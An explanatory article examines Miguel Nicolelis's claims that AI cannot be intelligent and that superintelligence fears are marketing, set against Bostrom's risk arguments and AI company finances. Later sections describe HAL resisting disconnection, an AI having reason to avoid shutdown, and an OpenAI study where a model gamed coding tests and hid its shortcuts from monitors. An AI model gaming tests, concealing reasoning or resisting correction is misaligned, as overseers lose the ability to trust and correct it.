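# Miguel Nicolelis on superintelligence and existential risk from AI

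## Who is Miguel Nicolelis, and what has he said about superintelligent AI?

Miguel Nicolelis is a Brazilian physician and neuroscientist who helped pioneer the brain-machine interface, a system that turns recorded brain activity into commands for a device or sends signals from a device to the brain. He did much of this work at Duke University in North Carolina. Since at least 2013 he has told audiences in the United States and Brazil that no digital computer will reproduce the human mind, and he now often criticizes AI companies in the Brazilian press.

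Nicolelis has attacked claims about superintelligence, existential risk, the singularity and language models, sometimes in a single interview, so it is important to distinguish them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and some researchers believe that a superintelligence outside human control would pose one. The singularity is the predicted point at which machines surpass human intelligence and improve themselves beyond human control or understanding. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text.

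### The work on brains and machines

Paraplegic patients still dream that they are walking, swimming or playing football. Nicolelis told Brasil de Fato, a Brazilian newspaper, that their brains still produce the programs for movement, but the programs never reach the muscles because the channel between them has broken. A brain-machine interface bypasses the break. Sensors record the electrical activity of hundreds of neurons at once, in real time. A computer then uses a mathematical model to extract the intended movement from that activity, and the result drives a robotic hand or leg. Nicolelis dates the discovery that this could work to 1998.

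The middle step is statistical. In *Comentários a uma entrevista de Miguel Nicolelis*, the computer scientist Valdemar Setzer (2023) infers that the early experiments used multiple linear regression. This method multiplies each neuron's activity by a weight for that neuron and adds up the products to predict, say, where a cursor should go. Monkeys in Nicolelis's laboratory moved a cursor on a screen through brain activity alone, and drove the legs of a walking robot. Setzer calls the research purely empirical, though he doesn't mean this as a criticism. This kind of decoding requires a reliable relation between neural activity and movement, but no theory of how or why the brain generates the activity.

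The laboratory's best-known demonstration came at the opening of the 2014 World Cup in São Paulo. Juliano Pinto, who had been unable to use his legs for almost a decade, kicked a ball a few feet while wearing a brain-controlled robotic exoskeleton. In other experiments, brain implants let rats sense infrared light, and a link between the brains of several monkeys let them carry out tasks together, as the journalist Kathleen Miles recounts in the introduction to a 2015 interview with Nicolelis.

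Hachette Book Group's biography, *Miguel Nicolelis*, lists him as a distinguished professor of neuroscience at Duke's medical school and as founder of Duke's Center for Neuroengineering and the Walk Again project, which developed the exoskeleton. He retired from Duke as professor emeritus in 2021. He also founded a neuroscience institute in Natal, Brazil, and during the Covid-19 pandemic he coordinated the scientific committee of Brazil's northeastern states, which brought him news coverage unrelated to AI.

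Nicolelis has used artificial neural networks, the technique behind today's AI, since the 1990s to interpret the activity of real neurons. These networks are layered programs that learn to recognise patterns from examples, and language models are much larger than the ones he used. He regards neural networks as a statistical method of pattern recognition, and he objects to people turning a statistical tool into a new god, with a religion built underneath it that he calls "the church of technology" (translated from the Portuguese). In August 2026 he was still insisting that he was not "anti-tech", having used and developed such tools for some forty years. This background shows that he knows what a neural network is, but it is weaker evidence about what very large networks can do after training on much of the world's text, since a small network that decodes monkeys' brain signals gives little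 indication of that either way.

### Kurzweil and the copying of brains, 2013 to 2017

In February 2013, at an American Association for the Advancement of Science conference in Boston, Nicolelis called the singularity "a bunch of hot air". He was answering Ray Kurzweil, a futurist Google had recently hired as a director of engineering. Kurzweil predicted that machine intelligence would exceed human intelligence and that people would be able to download their thoughts and memories into computers. "Downloads will never happen," Nicolelis said. He added that "the brain is not computable and no engineering can reproduce it", according to an MIT Technology Review report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society.

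Kurzweil had already offered a reply of sorts in his book *How to Create a Mind*, where he argued that billions of cells and trillions of connections do not by themselves make the brain's basic method complex. The two men agreed more about the future of the human body than the insult suggests, since both expected people to absorb machines into themselves. Nicolelis imagined implants that would let people sense X-rays or operate distant machines by thought. He dismissed Kurzweil because he thought computers could not copy the brain. He said the brain's important features arise from unpredictable interactions among billions of cells, and that no number of computer chips would create a consciousness. His reported remarks do not address machines that might outperform people without copying a brain.

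In 2015 Nicolelis expanded the argument into a book, *The Relativistic Brain*, written with the mathematician Ronald Cicurel. According to Danaylov (2015), in *Miguel Nicolelis and Ronald Cicurel*, the two argue on neurophysiological, evolutionary, mathematical and computational grounds that no Turing machine, the abstract model of a digital computer, can simulate the brain. This time his opponents were people who wanted to build such a simulation, above all the Human Brain Project, a European programme with a billion euros in funding that aimed to model the brain in a supercomputer. Many other neuroscientists also thought the project unrealistic, and by 2015 it was already undergoing reform.

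Two other remarks from the interview with Miles have proved more relevant to the argument over AI. Nicolelis warned that with heavy use of computers "we will begin to resemble our machines", because the brain adapts to whatever it encounters most often. He also predicted that text composed by a computer would be dry, with "no metaphors, no second meanings and so no irony". But language models now produce metaphor and irony on request. Setzer is as sure as Nicolelis that computers will never have feelings or intuition. Yet he conceded in 2023 that systems like ChatGPT write text that only people with a very good command of the language could match, and that no computer scientist would have thought this possible ten years earlier.

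By 2017, Nicolelis's main worry had become the effect of digital technology on human brains. In January of that year he published *Are we at risk of becoming biological digital machines?* (2017) in the journal *Nature Human Behaviour*. Later that year he wrote an essay in the *Wall Street Journal*, which Electronic Design's *Neuroscientist offers warning on brain-machine interface* (2017) summarised on 23 October. "Digital technology will never surpass what our brains can do," he wrote, adding that it can shape them, "and that is the biggest danger". Quoting only the first half of that sentence leaves out his warning about the danger to the brain.

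The first half of that sentence still goes further than the reported Boston remarks about copying. The claim that technology will never *surpass* the brain is about performance, which is also what Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is about.

### Musk and "bad science fiction"

Nicolelis's quarrel with Elon Musk is about brain implants. Musk's company Neuralink had released a video of a monkey playing the video game *Pong* through an implant, and Yarlagadda, in *Elon Musk's Neuralink is "bad science fiction," brain science pioneer says*, asked Nicolelis what he made of it. Very little, it turned out. His own laboratory had had wireless implants in monkeys since 2014, he said, and Neuralink had done nothing he would call innovative. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the company, had once been his student. (An anonymous source in the same article, who knew of Hodak's time in the laboratory,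 gave Neuralink more credit, for better engineering and for taking the technology directly to patients.)

Nicolelis called Neuralink's business model "bad science fiction", particularly its promise that people would one day store their memories elsewhere. He said the company would never get anyone to learn French by uploading French grammar. He does not appear to have used that phrase, or the word "hype", about superintelligence or a takeover by machines. The closest remark on record is from 2013, when he directed the phrase "hot air" at the singularity and Kurzweil. His complaint about Neuralink resembles his later complaints about AI firms, since in both he says that technology companies sell what they cannot deliver. But the Neuralink complaint does not imply that superintelligence is unlikely.

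### The *Folha* interview of July 2023

On 9 July 2023, about seven months after ChatGPT's release, the newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* published an interview with Nicolelis by Pedro Teixeira. Setzer reproduces it in full, in Portuguese, and comments after each answer. The interview is the widest-ranging of Nicolelis's statements on AI and the hardest to summarize.

Teixeira brought up Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who did much to develop artificial neural networks and spent about a decade at Google. Nicolelis replied that Hinton talked "a lot of absurdities" (in translation), such as that AI was already ten times superior to human intelligence. That figure is Hinton's view as reported by Nicolelis and the newspaper, not a quotation from Hinton. When Teixeira pointed out that Hinton was judging by results, meaning the speed of the answers and the number of languages, Nicolelis said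 that the tortoise is extremely intelligent and merely slow. In his view, speed and efficiency matter to the market, whereas an organism's intelligence exists to keep it alive in a changing environment. He granted that a computer can beat the world chess champion, but said that chess has fixed rules and that the same computer could not survive a match night at the stadium of Palmeiras, a São Paulo football club.

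He was just as curt with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had written that AI had hijacked the system. Nicolelis answered that AI "hijacked nothing" (again in translation) and that the human species is hijacking its own evolution. He also had an older grievance: Harari had cited experiments connecting one brain to another as if they opened the way to sharing feelings or reading minds, when, according to Nicolelis, the brains exchanged motor commands.

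Two of Teixeira's questions came closer to the subject of superintelligence. One cited an estimate by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, that the human mind risked becoming obsolete for the labour market by 2037. Nicolelis said that this depended on the meaning of production and obsolescence, and repeated his view that much of the mind is non-computable, meaning that no step-by-step procedure on a digital computer could reproduce it. He did not discuss the date, or which jobs a machine might do without these non-computable faculties.

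He was also asked whether he agreed with researchers and people in the technology industry who had warned of risks to the species. "The risks are tremendous," he said (translated), and he called for human supervision, using as his example HAL, the computer that kills its crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It would therefore be wrong to list him among those who think there is nothing to fear from AI. In the same interview, he called Hinton's estimate of machine intelligence absurd. The two answers are compatible if a system can be dangerous without being intelligent in his sense of the word.

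He made a less careful prediction about ChatGPT that week. On 12 July 2023 the Brazilian magazine *Fórum* reported his forecast that it would vanish as quickly as it had grown, but it did not.

### The overlords and "NiNA", 2025 and 2026

His later statements focus increasingly on the people who own the machines rather than the machines themselves. In April 2025 Revista Fórum's *IA* (2025) summed up his position as "neither a panacea nor the end of times" (translated), though the wording is the magazine's and may not be his. That November he predicted that the AI bubble was about to burst, according to Dayane Santos's *Nicolelis* (2025) on the news site Brasil 247. By then he had also written fiction. The Santos Dumont Institute's *Autograph session with Miguel Nicolelis in Natal takes place on August 18th* (2025) announces a signing of his first science-fiction novel, *Nada Mais Será Como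 Antes* ("Nothing Will Be the Same Again"), in which an uncle and niece, both scientists, uncover a conspiracy to control people's minds and the fate of humanity.

In a June 2026 interview on Brazilian television, Nicolelis previewed a different book from the novel. Brasil 247's *Nicolelis alerta para riscos da IA e critica data centers no Brasil* (2026) describes this book only as new and reports his thoughts from it on AI and the concentration of power. No title or publication date seems to have become public by early December 2026. In the same interview, he said that for the first time in history people had created something that could endanger their future, because it would keep them from knowing how to make that future for themselves. This comes close to the second half of the definition of existential risk, the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, but the danger he describes comes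 from dependence on private platforms, not from a machine with its own aims.

Two days later he blamed the "overlords" of AI, telling the same programme that they were exploiting young people's loss of faith in politicians to do away with democracy. According to Santos (2026), in *A democracia representativa está morrendo no mundo todo*, their project is a global "technocratic monarchy" (translated), which is the takeover Nicolelis fears, if he fears one.

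He took a different position in an August 2026 interview with the news portal Terra, *Miguel Nicolelis reflete sobre impacto real da IA* (2026). He said the belief that digital systems could reproduce the brain, and later the mind, is a great illusion that dates from the cybernetics of the 1940s and persists eighty years later. He also said the heads of AI companies know that they are not dealing with intelligence and sell a mirage through what he calls the marketing of fear. He claimed that AI makes no difference at all to the life of the ordinary person, which is hard to reconcile with the danger he had described in June and with his remark in the same interview that human work in journalism, illustration and audiovisual production was disappearing.

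Nicolelis describes AI as "neither intelligent nor artificial" (*nem inteligente, nem artificial*), a phrase now shortened to "NiNA". He told *Folha* in 2023 that he had been saying this for years and that the linguist Noam Chomsky had begun to say it too. *A inteligência artificial não é inteligente nem artificial* (Silva and Paniago, 2025) connects his critique with the teaching of scientific and technological literacy. Anderson Rohe, a researcher at a think tank of the Brazilian software industry, attributes the acronym to him in a column that looks ahead to 2026, along with the claim that AI is one of the greatest hoaxes humanity has produced. Nicolelis used the acronym in a talk in São Paulo on 1 September 2026, where he also said that the brain is not a computer, "never was and never will be" (translated), according to Terra's *Nem inteligente, nem artificial* (2026).

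Nicolelis explained to *Folha* why he says AI is neither artificial nor intelligent. He said it is not artificial because human beings create it, which makes it natural. Setzer objects that any dictionary defines the artificial as what humans make, and that on Nicolelis's usage a tractor would be natural too. Setzer is right, but the claim about intelligence matters more. For Nicolelis, intelligence is a property that emerges in organisms as they interact with their surroundings and with one another, and natural selection produced it, so algorithms are "not intelligent by definition" (translated). Under that definition, even a program that beat every human being at every task would not be called intelligent.

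## Does his case against machine intelligence answer the case for existential risk?

That definition settles what to call such a program. It leaves open whether anyone could build one, and what would happen to people if they did. On this Nicolelis has a further argument, about what computers can and can't compute. He has given the parts of it in different interviews, and in order they run like this:

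1. Intelligence is a property of organisms, and natural selection produced it.
2. Much of the human mind is non-computable, including intuition, creativity and the sense of beauty.
3. Digital machines can only compute.
4. Therefore no digital machine can be intelligent, and none will surpass the human mind.

Nicolelis concludes that no machine can be intelligent and that none will surpass the human mind. The first claim follows from his definition of intelligence alone, so someone who fears superintelligence could accept it and still worry. The second would address that fear, but it depends on his argument about computability.

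### What "non-computable" means

In the mid-1930s, when Alan Turing and Alonzo Church worked out the theory of computation, a "computer" was a person who did sums by rote. *The Church-Turing Thesis* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997) defines a method as effective if it has a finite number of exact instructions, produces its result in a finite number of steps, and can be carried out by a person with only pencil and paper and no insight. Turing described an abstract machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that such a machine can carry out every effective method. The all-purpose version of Turing's machine is also a simplified model of almost every digital computer built since.

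Some questions have no effective method for answering them. The textbook example is the halting problem, which the logician Martin Davis formulated in the 1950s. The problem is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop. If a program H could always do this, someone could write a program D that reads the text of another program and uses H to determine whether that program stops when it runs on its own text. D then runs forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When D runs on its own text, it must therefore run forever if it stops, and stop if it runs forever. This is a contradiction, so H can't exist.

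This proof rules out a single method that works for every program, but a machine can often answer the question easily for a particular program.

Nicolelis applies the idea to things that are much harder to define than halting. "What is the formula for beauty?" he asked *Folha* (translated), in the interview that Setzer reproduces. Perhaps nobody can write one, but the lack of a formula for a task is weak evidence that a computer can't do it. Nobody can write down the rule by which people recognise a face either, yet neural networks learn to recognise faces from examples. Nicolelis's own laboratory extracted intended movements from brain signals without a theory of how the brain produced them.

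His argument about the Church-Turing thesis itself is stronger. In 2015 he told Miles that people misread the thesis, because Church and Turing never meant it to apply to the natural world, and he's right. The philosopher John Searle, for example, wrote that it follows trivially from Church's thesis that a digital computer can simulate the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects this inference, because Church and Turing were analysing what a person can calculate by rote, and whether a Turing machine can simulate physical systems, including brains, depends on the laws of physics. Quantities that vary continuously do pose a difficulty, since they can take any real number as a value and a Turing machine can handle only the computable ones.

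This leaves the question open, but Nicolelis believes he has settled it. According to the Nicolelis Lab, *The Relativistic Brain* refutes the possibility of any Turing machine ever simulating the human brain's capacities. The book places much of the brain's non-computable part in electromagnetic fields, which neurons generate when they fire and which then act back on the neurons. Danaylov says it also offers 23 predictions that other scientists could use to falsify the theory. That is to its credit, but a theory that experiments could still overturn can't prove that such a simulation is impossible.

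The existential risk may not depend on simulating a brain exactly. Nicolelis compares the brain to the weather and the stock market, whose behaviour "diverges from equations". But weather services compute useful forecasts without predicting every gust correctly, and a machine would not need to predict a person's next thought to do that person's work.

### Turing's oracle and Gödel's theorem

Nicolelis also cites Turing in support. He told *Folha* that Turing knew his machine couldn't solve certain problems and would have to call on an oracle, and that "the oracle is a human being" (translated). Setzer, who had studied Turing's life, didn't recognise the remark.

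The oracle comes from Turing's *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939). Turing supposes "some unspecified means of solving number-theoretic problems" and declines to describe it further, "apart from saying that it cannot be a machine". He then gives an ordinary machine one extra kind of step, asking the oracle a question and receiving the correct answer, to see what would still be out of reach. He shows that machines with an oracle can't settle every question about such machines, by the same reasoning he had used in 1936 for machines without one.

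Turing doesn't call the oracle human, and it could hardly be a person. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* points out, the oracle would immediately answer a question about any Turing machine that no person could answer in every case. Nicolelis may have had something else in mind. Turing's 1936 paper mentions "choice machines", which wait for a human being to make a choice, and Turing's teacher Max Newman later likened the oracle to a mathematician having an idea. In the 1939 paper, Turing also discusses intuition at some length and concludes that no formal logic could wholly eliminate the need for it.

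But by 1945, according to the same entry, Turing seems to have changed his mind and become convinced that computable operations were enough for all the brain's mental activity. This matters because Nicolelis also told Miles that a computer will never produce intuition, and that the logician Kurt Gödel had shown that mathematicians need it. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic contains true statements that the system can't prove. One such statement amounts to "this statement has no proof in this system". The physicist Roger Penrose argued that mathematicians can nevertheless see that it is true, so their minds must do something beyond computation, as Noema's *The Mind Is More Than A Machine* recounts.

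But the statement is only sure to be true if the system is consistent, and people have no infallible way of telling whether it is. Turing replied in 1947 that mathematicians make mistakes and that machines should be allowed to make them too. "If a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent," he said. Gödel's theorem limits systems that never assert a falsehood, and people and language models both sometimes do. Penrose has answers to this, and the dispute continues, but Nicolelis can't treat it as settled by Gödel.

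### Bostrom's argument and the missing premise

Nicolelis and Bostrom don't seem to have debated each other publicly, so a comparison has to draw on their separate statements. The closest thing to a debate in print may be Rohe's *Superinteligência artificial e o futuro da humanidade*, which contrasts Nicolelis's scepticism with a 2025 open letter from the non-profit Future of Life Institute. The letter called for a halt to work on superintelligence until there is public support and a scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

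In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, leaving open how anyone would build it and whether it would be conscious. He discusses several routes to it. One is copying a human brain into software, which Nicolelis's book with Cicurel would rule out if its argument is right. Another is writing or training an AI that works differently from a brain, and a proof that brains can't be copied wouldn't rule that out.

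Bostrom had already set out two further claims in his 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will*. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means something like skill in predicting, planning and finding means to an end, and he sees no reason why this skill should make an agent kind. One of his examples in the book is an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means. Both the sand-counter and a machine with an entirely different goal would have a use for energy and computing power, and a reason to avoid being switched off, since neither could pursue its goal while off.

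If a machine outperformed people at nearly everything and had a goal that left out their welfare, it would have both a reason and the ability to take resources that people need. Bostrom compares humanity's position with that of gorillas, whose fate now depends on human goodwill. He also tells a fable, which the physicist Marcelo Gleiser (2014) retells, about sparrows who want an owl to look after them. A few object that nobody knows how to tame an owl, but the rest go to look for an owl egg anyway.

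The argument for existential risk also has gaps. The orthogonality thesis implies only that a capable machine could have a dangerous goal, not that the training methods people use will produce one. Neither thesis shows that anyone will build a superintelligence. But the argument doesn't require a machine to have intuition, a sense of beauty or an evolutionary history.

Nicolelis's argument answers the case for existential risk only if the abilities that give power over the world, such as science, engineering, strategy and persuasion, depend on the non-computable part of the mind. He hasn't defended that premise. Without it, a reader could accept everything he says about organisms and Turing machines and still expect a machine that is unintelligent in his sense to outperform people in all of these abilities.

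His own chess example shows why his argument doesn't settle the question of risk: a machine can beat a person without human intuition. Nicolelis calls the computer that beats the world champion merely "more efficient" (translated). Setzer, who agrees with him about most of this, adds that a grandmaster finds a promising move by intuition and then checks it, while the computer calculates moves and replies. Nobody has extracted the grandmasters' method and put it into a program. Even if Nicolelis is right that the grandmaster's intuition is non-computable, the grandmaster still loses, and calling the computer more efficient doesn't change that.

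Nicolelis's reply, that chess has fixed rules and the world doesn't, is a good one. He told *Folha* that the chess computer can't generalise its intelligence. Bostrom would agree, since he says the program Deep Fritz is not a superintelligence because it is clever only at chess. They would disagree about whether machines can become general. On that question, Nicolelis's reply is a claim about what computers will be able to do, which evidence can test.

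Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, sees no reason why people couldn't build AI at least as smart as themselves. In a blog post titled *Superintelligence*, he describes brains as "complex machines" that scientists understand better and better. He thinks AI could surpass people by having more memory and data and fewer of the biases that evolution left in them. But he says it is far from certain that anyone could build AI *wildly* more intelligent than humans, because many computational problems become exponentially harder as they grow. He was responding to a January 2022 article that predicted machines a billion times smarter than the brain, and he dismissed that number much as Nicolelis would have.

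Bengio starts from the premise that the brain is a machine, which Nicolelis denies. But Bengio's conclusion could hold without that premise. Even if the brain uses non-computable physics, a computer might match its abilities by other means, as computers did in chess.

### Testing the missing premise

Nicolelis himself turned to mathematics when he cited Gödel. Turing's 1939 paper gives Fermat's last theorem as an example of a number-theoretic problem, the kind the oracle answers. Andrew Wiles proved that theorem in the 1990s without an oracle.

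No machine can solve every problem of that kind, but no mathematician can either, so this limit alone doesn't show that machines can't do what great mathematicians do.

Language is a more direct test, and it has no fixed rules like those of chess. Nicolelis had expected text written by computers to lack metaphor and irony, but language models can produce both. Persuasion is one of the abilities that give power over the world, and it works largely through language, so the missing premise looks doubtful for at least that ability.

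Nicolelis could answer that writing about the world isn't the same as acting in it. Science, engineering and strategy also involve choosing which problem to work on and noticing when a plan has failed, and fluent text alone doesn't show that a machine can do either. If there is a barrier like the one he describes, machines' results on this open-ended work should level off below the human standard, even as the models improve.

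### What HAL shows

In his answer to *Folha* about risks to the species, Nicolelis does not use the non-computability argument. He called the risks tremendous and explained that a person who programs an AI system asks for something but may not consider that some ways of achieving it are unwelcome. In *2001*, HAL's mission was to bring the crew to a certain place, but its makers forgot to say that it mustn't kill them, so the mission could succeed with the whole crew dead.

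This is goal misspecification, which means giving a system an objective that leaves out limits its makers took for granted. It can happen in a system with nothing like a human mind. Suppose a program picks whichever plan gives the spacecraft the best chance of arriving. If one plan keeps the crew alive and has a 95% chance, and another kills them, saves their oxygen and has a 96% chance, the program picks the second because its score doesn't count the crew's lives. This involves no malice, and a better planner would only find more plans like it.

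Nicolelis also explains why such gaps are hard to close. When people delegate a mission, he said, they can't supply at once all the restrictions that evolution gave them. Elsewhere he uses evolution to argue that machines can't be intelligent, but here it explains why they would be dangerous, since a machine that never evolved among people lacks the limits that people take for granted. This is very close to the orthogonality thesis. HAL turns on the astronauts after learning that they plan to disconnect it, a detail of the film that Nicolelis leaves out and that is even closer to Bostrom's argument. A machine that is switched off can't complete its mission, so even an accidental gap in its instructions can give it a reason to resist correction.

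Real systems already show a mild version of the problem. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described a model that took shortcuts on programming tasks, making the tests pass without doing the work. Its written reasoning often mentioned the shortcuts. When the researchers trained the model hard against such reasoning, hoping to reduce the shortcuts, it kept taking them but its reasoning no longer revealed them. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone.

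A hidden shortcut in training differs from a murdered crew mostly in how much the system can do and how much people have let it control. A system that isn't very capable could still cause a disaster if, for example, someone put it in charge of weapons. But a machine would have to be extremely capable to defeat every attempt to stop it, as Bostrom fears, and that capability is the part of the case Nicolelis rejects.

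So it matters why the present danger is low. The AI company Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing aims their makers didn't intend. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, examined this claim in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). METR's best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to safeguards or to the training meant to align the models.

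Nicolelis considers those limits permanent. If he is wrong, people will have to rely on the human supervision he called for in 2023, and METR was not confident that the methods behind Anthropic's report would detect a higher risk.

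## Is the fear of superintelligence a way of selling AI?

Nicolelis thinks that no digital machine can match the human mind, and that many people who build these machines say one soon will in order to make money. He made the argument most fully to Terra in August 2026, calling the practice "marketing of fear". He said that AI companies haven't found a market, because AI makes no difference to ordinary people, and that they make no profit, so they depend on raising their valuations, the prices that investors put on them. In his account, a company that announces it is creating "a true God" (translated) signals great power, and people then put money into what he described as a pyramid. He also said that even the companies' scientific directors know that this isn't intelligence, and that the future they call inevitable is not certain to happen.

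Terra explains the marketing of fear as a strategy that uses insecurity and urgency to persuade people to buy. Nicolelis's explanation easily fits a manager who has a reason to buy AI because he worries that competitors will pull ahead. But someone who worries that AI will kill everyone has a reason to want it stopped, and Nicolelis didn't discuss extinction by AI in that interview. His explanation covers that fear only if investors who hear that AI could kill us conclude that the company building it is worth owning. Some of them may, but that needs separate evidence.

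### The church of technology

The religious comparison goes back at least to the 2023 *Folha* interview, where he spoke of a "church of technology". When Pedro Teixeira mentioned the armies of people who label data for AI systems, Nicolelis answered that there were also "armies of evangelists" (translated). In Setzer's transcript, Nicolelis responds to a question about Geoffrey Hinton by complaining about technology marketers who claim things that sound true but "don't have the proof".

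Like Nicolelis, some prominent figures in AI use religious language to describe it. Hinton has called AI "godlike", and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has called its technology a "magic intelligence in the sky". The investor Peter Thiel has argued that AI could help bring about the Antichrist, according to the National Catholic Reporter.

Other critics have reached similar conclusions. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) describes technology "prophets" who present a godlike superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people able to keep humanity safe from it. In an interview, *A teoria do apocalipse da IA* (Garcia, 2026), the philosopher Luciano Floridi attributes the theory of an AI apocalypse to disinformation, propaganda, interests and greed. Voices of VR quotes the linguist Emily Bender as writing that people use the phrase "artificial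 intelligence" when they will profit from others believing that their technology resembles humans. Bender helped coin the description of language models as "stochastic parrots", which Nicolelis told *Folha* he agreed with completely.

Money can't explain where this language came from, though. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, first noticed apocalyptic talk about AI in the early 2000s. It reminded him of early Christianity, with cosmic laws of science in place of God. Ray Kurzweil was among the theorists who inspired his 2010 book on the subject. Geraci says in an Associated Press story carried by MarketBeat that twenty years ago the fantasy "wasn't really generating a lot of money". He is surprised by how widespread it has become, and the story gives profitability as one reason. So Nicolelis may well be right about why people now hear so much of this talk, even if the people who started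 it had little to sell.

### Do AI companies have customers and profits?

Anthropic's accounts show that at least one AI company earns money from customers, contrary to Nicolelis's claim to Terra that raising valuations was the only form of revenue AI companies had. The company had to disclose its accounts because it has filed to sell shares to the public. It took in $16.95 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Most of this came from customers who pay by the token, a small unit of the data that a model processes, and a smaller part came from subscriptions.

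He was closer to the truth about profit. Anthropic made a profit of $974 million in the second quarter but had an operating loss of $567 million in the third, when it spent about $1.03 for every dollar it took in. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the change to the cost of short-term computing power. The first public version of its S-1 filing had shown a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. But a net loss can include large items unrelated to running the business, so the quarterly operating figures are a better guide to whether selling AI is profitable.

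At the moment it roughly breaks even, but the company has also promised to spend far more. Its commitments to buy computing power come to $895.4 billion, which is about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. To meet them, Anthropic will probably need much higher sales or a lot more of other people's money. Its growth had already slowed by the third quarter, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Nicolelis is right that a company in this position depends heavily on investors' confidence. (None of these accounts were public when he spoke in August.)

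His claim that AI makes no difference to the ordinary person is much weaker. OpenAI said in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. In 2023, when Nicolelis predicted that ChatGPT would disappear, it had about 100 million, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (October 2025). It's hard to believe that so many people return to something that makes no difference to them, though a count of users doesn't measure how much the program helps them, and some may use it for trivial things.

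Nicolelis cited American research showing that the great majority of companies that tried to adopt AI saw no financial gain and had higher costs. He also said that AI costs more than the employees dismissed to make way for it. Terra doesn't name the studies, so readers can't check which companies they covered or how long the researchers waited for a gain to appear. Anthropic's sales could be consistent with most adopters seeing no gain in a given year, since companies often pay for new tools before they learn to use them well, and a minority of heavy users can account for most of the spending.

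Economy-wide evidence gives Nicolelis some support. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". He estimated that building data centres had so far raised US output by about 0.3%, or 0.6% with the accompanying stock market boom. These gains come from spending on AI and rising share prices, so they don't show that AI makes anyone more productive.

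Nicolelis says that human work in journalism and illustration is disappearing, which is puzzling if, as he also says, AI costs more than workers and brings in nothing. One possible explanation is in the *Folha* interview, where he called AI capitalism's great marketing tool for a different reason. An employer can tell a worker to accept a tenth of their present pay or lose the job to an application. The threat can work even if the application does the job badly, as long as the worker believes it.

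### The bubble that was about to burst

In November 2025, Nicolelis forecast that the bubble was about to burst and warned of a crisis like the big ones of recent decades. His main evidence, as Santos reported it, was that the chipmaker Nvidia had come to represent the equivalent of 16% of US gross domestic product. The figure presumably compares Nvidia's market value with what the country produces in a year. It's a fair sign of how much investors expect from the company, but it doesn't mean that Nvidia accounts for 16% of the American economy.

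A year later the crash he described hadn't come, and companies were borrowing heavily to build more. In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned that this borrowing was adding to risks in the global financial system, Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a supplier invests in a customer that then spends the money on the supplier's products, which makes both look healthier than outside demand alone would. Share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures despite recent falls, and they depended on AI producing the profits investors expected.

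So his timing was wrong, but a central bank now takes the risk he pointed to seriously. Even if the crash comes, it won't settle the argument about superintelligence. Internet shares collapsed in 2000, but the internet kept growing. Share prices fall when profits disappoint, and fierce competition or too much debt can cause that however capable the technology is.

### Who gives the warnings?

The early history of the fear of superintelligence doesn't fit the claim that it is only a sales technique, because people with nothing to sell helped spread it. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and would be the last invention people need make, provided that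 it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. Good wanted someone to build such a machine, but there was no AI industry for him to promote. Bostrom, too, made his case as an academic philosopher.

Hinton is an awkward example for Nicolelis. In May 2023, Hamilton reported in *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter* (2023) that Hinton had recently resigned from a high-profile job at Google specifically to share his concerns. "I have suddenly switched my views," Hinton said, about whether these systems would become more intelligent than people. Two months later, when asked about Hinton, Nicolelis complained about marketers. Hinton may have been wrong about what the machines could do, and Nicolelis was entitled to ask for proof. But it is hard to explain Hinton's resignation as an attempt to market Google's products. Some of what he feared, such as leaders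 using AI to sway elections and fight wars, doesn't require the machines to have aims of their own.

That spring more than 1,000 researchers and technologists had also signed a letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development. One of them was Elon Musk, who announced his own AI company in July. Musk may have wanted time to catch up with his competitors, but that is a much less plausible explanation for why the others signed.

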